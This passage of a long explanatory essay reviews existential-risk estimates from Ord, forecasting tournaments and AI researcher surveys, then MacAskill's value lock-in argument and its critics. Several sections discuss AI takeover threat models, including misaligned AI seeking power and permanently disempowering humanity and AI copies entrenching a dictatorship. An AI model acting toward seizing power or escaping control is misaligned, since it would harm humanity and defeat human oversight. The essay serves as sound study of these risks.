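The same article sets out two ways to understand probability. For a frequentist, a probability describes how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. When a good weather forecaster gives a one in six chance of rain, it rains on about one in six of those days. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk in a similar way by counting craters on the Moon. Jean-Marc Salotti used that record in 2022 to estimate a 1 in 300 million chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century, far below Ord's one in a million for asteroids and comets. There is no such record of humanity losing its future, so researchers can't estimate that probability by counting past cases.

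Ord uses probability in the Bayesian sense, as a measure of how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. An existential catastrophe by 2120 would surprise him about as much as rolling a particular number with a fair die. The article describes such probabilities as mainly a ranking, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids. But Ord needs more than a ranking because he also estimates the total risk, and ranks can't be added up.

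No single outcome could prove Ord wrong. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in six or one in 1,000. If humanity gets through the century safely, that person should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to about 55 per cent, because a safe century was likely on either figure. A reader who replied to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird's commentary on the table, concluded that calling a lone estimate of this kind accurate or inaccurate is basically meaningless. One can only test how well a person's probabilities match events on other questions, and hope that the skill carries over.

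An estimate can still be unreasonable if it ignores evidence, contradicts the author's other beliefs, or comes from a method that does badly wherever it can be tested. Fodor and Thorstad make criticisms of this sort, which can be assessed before 2120.

Aird defended the decision to publish estimates, arguing that numbers let readers see exactly where they disagree with Ord. He was surprised, for example, that Ord rated the risk from "other environmental damage" as high as that from nuclear war and ten times higher than that from natural pandemics. He also thought it unfortunate that longtermists had made so many strategic decisions without first collecting and criticising a wide range of estimates.

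Aird worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number you hear. He admitted that just learning Ord's estimates had moved his own views towards them, and he urged people to record what they would have thought otherwise. If later estimates resembled Ord's, that might be because Ord was right or because everyone had started from his table.

Anchoring can strongly affect estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked members of the public about human extinction, their median answer was 5 per cent in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee thought that experts and practised forecasters would be less easily swayed, but nobody had yet measured by how much.

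### The 2022 tournament

That announcement presented the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most elaborate attempt to get estimates from people other than Ord. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted dozens of events. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about politics and economics over a year or two. Most experts specialised in a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war. Over four stages, the participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments.

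Because the organisers could not pay winnings after an extinction or wait until 2100 to pay them, they rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting what the other participants would say. People who do this well also seem to be more accurate on short-range questions, but no one knows whether that holds for forecasts about the end of the century.

These were the median forecasts for 2100:

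| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explained. Ord's existential catastrophe differs from both because it excludes disasters that humanity could recover from and includes a permanent dictatorship. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless compared the tournament's extinction figures with Ord's one in six as though they measured the same thing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much AI risk a society should accept for faster growth, likewise describes Ord's one in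 six as a probability of human extinction.

The specialists' 3 per cent for extinction by AI is compatible with Ord's 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from AI if most such catastrophes would leave people alive but powerless. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is much harder to reconcile with Ord's figure. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord considered engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. Specialists on nuclear war gave extinction alone more than five times the probability that Ord gave to all existential catastrophes from nuclear war.

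The participants, who had spent months on the question, were also much further apart than can be seen from the medians. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 5th and 95th percentiles for extinction from AI were about one in a million and 37 per cent, a difference of a factor of several hundred thousand. Ord had said that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

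There are reasons to distrust both groups. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so many of the experts probably knew Ord's arguments and may have joined because they found them convincing. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5 per cent, and one participant suspected that people had treated Ord's 10 per cent as the upper limit of respectable opinion. Some participants took little care, and one recalled answers that made an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050. More than half of the experts dropped out. Not all superforecasters agree with the tournament's median. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent.

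The organisers had hoped the groups would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when a prediction is too distant for anyone to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

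For a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who already disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12 per cent. This project did ask about existential catastrophe, but defined it narrowly as extinction, or a collapse that held the world's population below one million or its output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Unlike Ord's definition, this excludes a future in which AI systems take permanent control, keep some people alive and run a booming economy.

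### What has happened since the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more severely. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, AI systems did much better than most participants had expected. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all four results, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent.

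The data do not show that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had expected too much from green technology, and individual forecasters typically did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change. People who did well on the short-range questions were about as worried about 2100 as people who did badly. The AI results weaken one argument for low estimates, the belief that powerful AI is far away, but a mathematics contest provides little evidence about whether such AI would escape human control.

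In 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but they have since changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

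Ord had put the chance of AGI within a century at 50 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent, while keeping his 20 per cent chance of losing control, would increase his estimate of AI risk from 10 to 16 per cent. The same change would increase Fodor's estimate only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,250. Almost all of the gap between their estimates comes from what they expect to happen after AGI arrives.

### What AI researchers think

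Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but the respondents spend much less time on each answer. The largest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

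This wording is closer to Ord's meaning than the tournament's, because it includes a future in which people survive but are powerless, but it set no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 per cent for a version limited to the next hundred years. Ord's 10 per cent therefore falls between the typical researcher's answer and the mean, which is raised by a worried minority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of something "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" when asked how good or bad the outcome would be if AI could outperform humans at every task.

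These results show that Ord's estimate is not unusual among people who build AI, but they are weaker evidence that it is correct. People who know how to train a model are not necessarily experts on whether humans could control a much more capable one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many skilled researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question before the discussion began.

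Estimates from famous individuals are no easier to average. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI pioneers Yann LeCun at under 0.01 per cent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent and Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent. It warns that these estimates do not all refer to the same outcome.

### Ord's revisions, and the estimates in 2026

Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave to a conference of effective altruists in February 2024. He declined to give new numbers, because the old ones were rounded and he thought none had changed much, but he did say whether the risks had risen or fallen.

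The risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst of the standard emissions scenarios. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. They now thought the likely range was 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95 per cent chance that it would be below 5°C. Much of Ord's original concern had come from the possibility of extreme warming. He observed that people had reduced the danger by changing the path of emissions, while the new warming estimates showed that it had always been smaller than they feared.

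The risk from nuclear war had risen. In the book Ord had called war between great powers this decade "almost unthinkable", and then Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and he expected stockpiles to grow. Larger stockpiles would bear directly on his estimate, which he had kept low partly because nobody knew how a war with existing arsenals could end humanity. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn.

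Ord thought the risks from pandemics and AI had changed a lot, but that it was unclear whether they had risen or fallen overall. Because language models had absorbed a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, he thought the difficulty was now "making them care" about human values rather than teaching them what those values are. Competition between the largest technology companies had made the situation worse, though new interest from governments had helped. He was reassured that the leading systems were no longer agents like the game-playing programs he had in mind when he wrote the book, and that their abilities might level off near the human range because they learned from human text.

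The point about agents is now somewhat weaker. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

The expert panel's newest estimates of the danger date from May and June 2026. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause one by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if it progresses rapidly. The 10 per cent figure happens to equal Ord's, but it is for a disaster that humanity might well survive and recover from. The 2 per cent figure may not assume slow progress in the ordinary sense. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique of the panel's first report,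 argued that the report's "slow" scenario already came close to AGI.

In March 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a mean forecast of 5 per cent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. AI also makes up roughly three fifths of the risk in Ord's table. Experts on the 2026 panel attribute about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow.

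## What did What We Owe the Future say about AI?

MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover this century at around 3 per cent, compared with Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI. AI is nevertheless central to *What We Owe the Future*, because MacAskill thinks it could make one set of values permanent. He shares Ord's main worry, about systems that nobody can control, but he begins with systems that do exactly what their owners want and might keep doing it forever.

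MacAskill warns of *value lock-in*, an event after which one set of values governs the world for an extremely long time. He compares history to molten glass, which can be shaped only until it sets. He thinks society can still be changed, but that AGI could make it rigid. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) considers it contentious that history is flexible early and rigid later.

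### The abolition of slavery

The argument starts from the claim that values are *contingent*, meaning they could easily have turned out differently. If every technologically advanced society came to share the same morality, it would matter much less who built AGI first. MacAskill's main evidence against such convergence is the British campaign to abolish slavery.

Slavery was very profitable for Britain when Parliament turned against it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) quotes MacAskill's figures for the cost of abolition. The price of sugar rose by about half, which cost the British public £21 million over seven years. The government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. From 1807 to 1867, Britain also spent almost 2 per cent of its national income each year on making other countries give up the slave trade, partly by sending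 a naval squadron to West Africa. MacAskill argues that economic self-interest can't explain why Britain accepted these costs, and he gives much of the credit to activists, including early Quaker campaigners such as Benjamin Lay.

When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in August 2022, he said the Industrial Revolution could easily have started in the Netherlands, with very different moral results. The Netherlands was in some ways the first modern economy, yet petitions against slavery there attracted almost no signatures. He suggested there might be only about an even chance that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery. He accepted that abolition may have been part of a wider movement towards liberalism, but doubted that a society needs liberalism to develop modern technology.

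The figures are good evidence that economics did not force Britain to act, but weaker evidence that slavery would still be widespread if the campaign had failed. Alexander accepts that the abolitionists ended slavery sooner, but he suspects that other activists might have taken up the cause later. Even a century's delay would have been a disaster for millions of people, but it is short on the timescale of the book's subtitle, *A Million-Year View*. Abolition shows that campaigners can change the world's morals, but MacAskill's claim that such a change could become permanent relies on AGI.

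### How AGI could make values permanent

Ideologies have usually weakened over time because rulers die, their successors have other ideas, and rival powers conquer their states. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove all these causes.

People can copy software exactly and move it to new machines when the old ones wear out, so an AGI could outlive any human ruler and pursue its goals indefinitely if nothing altered them. Its makers might write those goals into the system directly, create agents that share their aims and act on their behalf, or upload their own minds to computers, if that becomes possible.

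AGI could also give a government or company the power to impose its goals on everyone else. If AGI sped up research enough, whoever had it first could gain an overwhelming lead in wealth and weapons. MacAskill recalls that one company, the East India Company, once ruled large parts of India. AI systems that escaped human control could gain the same power and use it to pursue their own goals. Once a single value system dominated the world, it would have no competitors to replace it.

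If a dictator staffed the army, the police and the courts with millions of copies of one loyal AGI, and ordered them to preserve the state's ideology, the dictator's death would change very little. The soldiers wouldn't mutiny, the judges wouldn't have doubts, and no foreign army would overthrow the regime.

Even people who are not tyrants could lock in bad values. In the interview, MacAskill imagined AGI arriving in second-century Rome, where slavery was normal and crowds enjoyed watching people die. Even if the Romans kept the technology under control, he would fear the world they built with it. He thinks people today have better values than the Romans but are still a long way from the best ones. If well-meaning people locked in their present views, the future might be good but much worse than it could have been.

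MacAskill therefore wants humanity to put off irreversible decisions. Ideally, people would spend a *long reflection*, a safe and stable period of perhaps many centuries, working out what a good society would be before they fixed its values or settled other star systems. Until then he favours free speech, political experiments and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He admits that this is paradoxical, since humanity would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

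The economist Robin Hanson finds the argument incomplete. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change, and that software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. He adds that immortal agents might keep competing with each other. He doubts that one AI will overtake everyone else suddenly enough to make lock-in by conquest possible. He also fears that any authority strong enough to protect a long reflection could itself impose permanent values.

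Hanson is right that lock-in requires more than perfect copying: it also needs a system that resists changes to its goals and an owner who can suppress every rival. But the argument can still hold if lock-in isn't permanent, because a cruel regime that lasted 10,000 years would be terrible even if it eventually fell.

MacAskill also gave 80,000 Hours some reasons for hope. Advanced societies might discover moral truths the way they discover facts about chemistry. Altruists might strike bargains with people who are merely selfish. Someone who wants great monuments, for example, might agree to keep the workers happy if it cost almost nothing. Both possibilities depend on nobody having imposed their own values first.

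### Measuring a lock-in

MacAskill judges an event's long-run importance by its significance, persistence and contingency. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives the formal version. *Significance* is the average value per unit of time that comes from a state of affairs. *Persistence* is how long it lasts. *Contingency* is the share of that time that depends on the event.

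Let *T* be how long the state of affairs lasts if the event happens. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the changes that the event makes to the total value and to the duration. Then

significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*, persistence = *T*, contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

and multiplying the three together gives Δ*V*, the total difference that the event makes.

To illustrate lock-in with invented numbers, suppose a dictatorship makes the world worse by 10 units of value per century, and AGI keeps it in power for 10,000 centuries. If nothing like it would otherwise have existed, contingency is 1 and the loss is 10 × 10,000 × 1 = 100,000 units. Without AGI, the same dictatorship might have lasted one century and done 10 units of harm. Almost all of the harm comes from persistence, which is why MacAskill cares so much about technology that could make a regime last.

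Low contingency can make the loss from an event far smaller. Suppose a rival would have imposed the same ideology a century later, and it would have ended on the same date. Stopping the first dictator would then prevent only one of the 10,000 centuries under that ideology, a loss of 10 × 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 units.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the framework as a rough guide, because even crude estimates can be informative when events differ in value by many orders of magnitude. But nobody has observed a lock-in by AGI, so anyone applying the framework to one has to guess how long it would last and what would have happened without it.

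This reasoning also changes how MacAskill sees other dangers. He told 80,000 Hours that a nuclear war could destroy most of the world's liberal democracies. He guessed there was about an even chance that liberal democracy would be dominant again once technology had recovered. If it wasn't, an authoritarian state might be the first to build AGI. He thought this risk could well matter more for the far future than the chance that the war would cause extinction.

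### Why an AI takeover is not extinction

Ord counts both extinction and permanent loss of control to AI as existential catastrophes. MacAskill separates them because extinction ends civilisation, while a takeover puts something else in charge of it. An AI that killed every human might still build cities and spread to other stars. In his words, the question is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues". He considers it an open question how good or bad an AI civilisation would be, so he treats takeover as a trajectory change, like other forms of value lock-in.

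So a person can care about AI safety for the sake of the long-term future without accepting that it is bad if future people never exist, because there will be a civilisation either way and what matters is how good it is.

Eli Lifland, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, thinks the distinction makes little practical difference. In Lifland (2022), *My take on What We Owe the Future*, he estimates that more than 90 per cent of takeovers by misaligned AI would cause extinction or be practically as bad. Most possible goals have nothing to do with human values, so he expects a civilisation built around an AI's goals to be close to worthless.

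MacAskill has another reason for separating survival from the quality of the future. In an endnote, he estimates that the expected value of civilisation continuing is less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. He contrasts this with Ord's view that humanity has roughly a fifty-fifty chance of something close to the best future if it avoids catastrophe over the next few centuries. If the best future has a value of 100, saving humanity from certain extinction is worth about 50 on Ord's view and less than 1 on MacAskill's. If MacAskill is right, most of the possible gain comes from improving the future humanity would have if it survived.

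MacAskill therefore prefers to avoid the term "existential risk". He has explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that people easily confuse it with the risk of extinction, and that it blurs two different ways of affecting the future.

### Stagnation

MacAskill thinks the most likely course for this century is stagnation, in which economic growth slows because technological progress slows. Scientists have already made the easier discoveries. He estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity growth has stayed the same or fallen slightly. Shrinking populations would also mean fewer researchers.

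Stagnation could be dangerous because people can already build nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer terrible diseases, but have no reliable defence against either. Each extra century of stagnation would add to the risk of disaster. Even if stagnation had a 90 per cent chance of lasting only two centuries and a 10 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, its expected length would be 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years. The society that eventually restarted growth, and perhaps built AGI, might also have worse values than people have today.

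MacAskill wrote in 2022 that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, because AGI could end stagnation by doing the research itself. Lifland, who expects AGI much sooner than MacAskill does and considers stagnation unlikely, thinks speeding up AI would be bad.

### MacAskill's probabilities

Ord put his estimates in a table in the main text. MacAskill put most of his in a single endnote, and readers have to infer some of the others.

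| Outcome this century | MacAskill | Where his figure comes from | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 35% | The book | 5% |
| Faster-than-exponential growth | 30% | The book | – |
| AI takeover | About 3% | The book | 35% |
| AI takeover that kills people | About 1.5% | The 80,000 Hours interview | – |
| Transformative AI | About 33% | Lifland's inference from the book | 80% |

In the interview, MacAskill repeated his 3 per cent estimate and said there was about a fifty-fifty chance that a takeover would kill people as well as disempower them. This implies the 1.5 per cent in the table, which is a rough upper limit on his estimate of extinction through AI takeover, since an AI could kill many people without killing everyone. He said he was more likely to die of cancer, a risk he put at about 20 per cent.

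MacAskill did not directly give a probability for AGI in the book. Lifland inferred a 33 per cent probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to transform the economy). This assumed that such AI would cause nearly all the faster-than-exponential growth, and added the 3 per cent probability of AI takeover to the probability of that growth.

If that inference is right, MacAskill is more optimistic than Ord on two counts. His figures imply a 33 per cent chance of AGI, compared with Ord's 50 per cent, and about a 9 per cent chance of takeover if AGI arrives, compared with Ord's 20 per cent. They differ more on what happens after AGI.

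Ord's figure covers existential catastrophes over a hundred years, whereas MacAskill's covers takeovers by 2100, some of which he thinks might turn out well. Ord thought even 2 per cent was not very different from his own estimate, so he might not have regarded 3 per cent as a serious disagreement.

MacAskill's estimate is sensitive to when AGI arrives. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI. With that figure and the same 9 per cent risk after AGI, his takeover estimate would rise to about 7 per cent. A 35 per cent chance of stagnation would also be much harder to reconcile with so high a chance of AGI.

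### The objection from other longtermists

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who shares MacAskill's concern for the long-term future, made the best-known criticism from inside the movement. The summary above her review for Asterisk, *What We Owe The Future* (2022), calls his views "eccentric — even within the movement he founded". She wrote that she agreed with 99 per cent of the worldview but had mixed feelings about the book.

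Piper mainly disagrees with MacAskill about how AI is likely to go wrong. He thinks developers will probably learn how to give AI the goals they choose, but may then choose badly. She thinks they are more likely to fail to give AI the goals they choose. Current training methods give systems goals that nobody directly programmed or can properly examine, and she expects this to become more dangerous as the systems become more powerful.

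The two views lead to different priorities. Improving the values of the people who will set an AI's goals is vital if developers can set those goals, but if they can't, it will not help much and technical research on control comes first. Piper thinks the longtermist case for campaigns to change values is weak unless lock-in is coming soon, because their effects may fade. She admires the abolitionists, but thinks their achievement "mostly justifies itself" through its benefits to enslaved people and their children and grandchildren.

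She also questioned how MacAskill used history. He describes people who changed the world for centuries, but doesn't say how many others tried and failed, or founded institutions that later abandoned their aims. His examples show that lasting influence is possible, but donors and campaigners also need to know how likely it is.

Lifland's complaint was partly about numbers. He split the path to an AI catastrophe by 2100 into six steps, following a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the previous ones had happened:

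- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and gain power (80 per cent);
- there are strong incentives to build and use it (85 per cent);
- making it safe is much harder than making it look safe (75 per cent);
- some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (90 per cent);
- they permanently disempower humanity (80 per cent);
- the result is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

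These multiply to about 35 per cent. They show where Lifland and MacAskill might disagree, but they are not strong evidence that MacAskill was wrong. One commenter found it suspicious that Lifland had given such similar answers to such different questions. Lifland said that further thought could move his estimate anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. Carlsmith first estimated 5 per cent and later raised this to more than 10.

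Lifland also worried that the book would mislead newcomers. A reader might finish it with no strong preference between working on AI, clean energy and economic growth, then join the movement and find that most longtermists thought AI mattered most. Lifland guessed that about a quarter of such people would feel tricked, and he preferred to give students *The Precipice*. Another member of the movement later called MacAskill's book confused about AI risk and said it had given many people the wrong idea of how longtermists think.

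In forum comments that Lifland quotes, MacAskill responded to the complaint about the book's emphasis. He said he had written for sceptics and wanted the book to stay relevant as priorities changed. If he had been writing for effective altruists, he would have included many more numbers and much more about AI. He also wrote that AI risk had not done well in public message testing, and that many people "just hate the idea".

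In the same discussion, MacAskill wrote that most people working on existential risk, himself included, probably thought AI accounted for the large majority of it. A reader of the book could easily miss this, which supports Lifland's point about clarity. MacAskill praised Lifland's review as constructive but said he was too busy to respond fully. In his comments, he explained why he had said so little about AI takeover but did not defend the 3 per cent figure.

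### How his views have changed since 2022

After the book came out, MacAskill announced on the forum that he would spend a year studying which problems deserved priority, especially in light of "astonishing (and terrifying)" developments in AI. By 2025, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him again, he had reorganised his work around AGI. He complained that people were rushing towards a world shared with advanced AI with no idea what a good version of that world would look like.

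That year he and Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, about the possibility that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. His emphasis had changed markedly since 2022, when he thought stagnation was most likely. The paper discusses new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, the rights of digital minds and the control of resources in space. It gives AI takeover little space because others had already covered it. Some readers objected that takeover was so dangerous that it should take priority over everything else.

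MacAskill developed his thinking about lock-in further in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025). According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026), he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring survival, and that the best possible future is a narrow target. Both ideas follow from the endnote in which he valued civilisation's continuation at less than 1 per cent of the best future.

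The essays also give a fuller account of how early choices could have permanent effects, which Hanson had found missing from the book. MacAskill considers how AGI could give people more control over the future and make later disruption less likely. He recommends preventing autocracy after AGI, making some commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion. In 2022 he had been unsure even whether to speed AI up.

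MacAskill thinks his other concerns would still matter if the risk of AI takeover were high. In a forum exchange, he imagined someone who puts that risk at 90 per cent and thinks that, even without a takeover, other problems would destroy half the future's value. The expected value of the future is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent of what it could be. Eliminating takeover risk would raise this to 50 per cent. Halving both problems would raise it to 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41 per cent, which he thinks would probably be easier than eliminating takeover risk.

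The example supports working on both, but it favours Piper's priorities. Halving the takeover risk alone would raise the value from 5 to 27.5 per cent, while halving only the other problems would raise it to 7.5 per cent. Someone who thinks takeover is that likely should put most effort into preventing it, unless the other problems are far easier to solve.

MacAskill still distinguishes AI takeover from human extinction, and he now seems more confident that people would survive a takeover. In 2022 he put the chance that a takeover would involve killing people at about 50%. He has since written on the forum that the human species continues in most scenarios where AI disempowers humanity, and that AI spreads to the stars in essentially all of them.

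MacAskill's recent work deals more directly with how AI systems should behave. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, reports that he wants developers to make advanced AI very averse to risk, pay it for its work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with it. A risk-averse AI that could count on being paid would have less reason to gamble on seizing power, even if its goals differed from its makers'. He still opposes aiming for any particular utopia, because nobody knows enough about the best possible future to choose one now.

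## Does the moral case for giving priority to the long-term future succeed?

Ord's warnings about extinction and MacAskill's about lock-in matter most if people alive now have strong reasons to care about people who will live long after them. MacAskill argues that they do, because future people count, there could be a great many of them, and people today can make their lives go better. He calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial, but thinks taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution".

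To show that future people count, MacAskill borrows an example from Parfit. A hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail and it shatters. Unless the hiker picks up the pieces, a child will cut herself on them. MacAskill thinks the hiker has just as much reason to pick them up if the child will come along in a century as if she will come next week. In a sequel that Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, the hiker returns after ten years and sees a child cut herself. The hiker is relieved to learn that she is eight, and so did not exist when the bottle broke, but few readers will share the relief.

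If humanity stayed at its present size for another 500 million years, about 50 quadrillion people would live in that time, or roughly six million for every person alive today.

### From "future people count" to "key priority"

These premises are not enough to make the long-term future a key priority. The philosopher Michael Plant (2023) showed this in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal *Utilitas*, by applying them to philosophers. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would conclude that helping them is a key moral priority. A longtermist also has to show that effort devoted to the far future does more good than the same effort devoted to, say, malaria. Plant complained that MacAskill's book never makes this comparison.

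MacAskill had made it a year earlier with Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). The paper is about the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. They claim that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they define as everything after about a hundred years from now, and that it does much more good then than in the near future.

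Their benchmark is bednets that protect against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of reducing catastrophic risk, using three estimates of the number of future people. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years. The middle estimate, 10^18, requires only a minute chance that people will settle the solar system, and the main estimate, 10^24, requires only a minute chance that they will settle the galaxy.

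| What $100 buys, in lives saved or the equivalent | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, so $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. If 10^24 people are expected to live in the future, that $100 would save a trillion lives in expectation. On the lowest estimate of future people, only AI safety does more good per dollar than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

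The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict within a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world, once reached, last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans would not evolve again, and rule by a superintelligent AI might be another. If the world could soon settle into one of these states, slightly raising the chance of a better one could matter for millions of years.

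Their argument also requires that benefits not matter less merely because they come later. At a discount rate of just 1 per cent a year, a life saved a thousand years from now would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life saved today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists, 38 per cent agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

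### From what is best to what people ought to do

Even if helping the far future does the most good, people may not be obliged to do it. Kieran Setiya opens *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review of MacAskill's book in the Boston Review, with the worry that they would be. He supposes that 8 trillion people are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 8 million lives, so a strict utilitarian should choose that over saving a million people today, and should even kill a million people to achieve it.

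MacAskill rejects that conclusion. He thinks people should respect rights even when violating them would do more good, and that they may give extra weight to those alive now. Greaves and MacAskill rely on the milder principle that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is modest and nobody's rights are at risk. A donor choosing between charities meets those conditions.

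Some philosophers reject even this. Karri Heikkinen argues that the case depends on whether many small benefits to different people can together outweigh a large benefit to one. If they can't, a tiny improvement in each of a trillion people's prospects does not outweigh one child's life. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton who fought in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects, yet may still have had a duty to fight. They concede that their examples do not involve declining to save identified people.

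Greaves and MacAskill are also uneasy about tiny probabilities. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They call this problem one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. A government that spends $1 billion to lower a risk by one in 100,000 is not doing anything strange, since people wear seat belts against smaller risks. Common sense is much less help in judging a donor who gives $10,000 to the same effort, which lowers the risk by only one in ten billion.

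### What Ord adds

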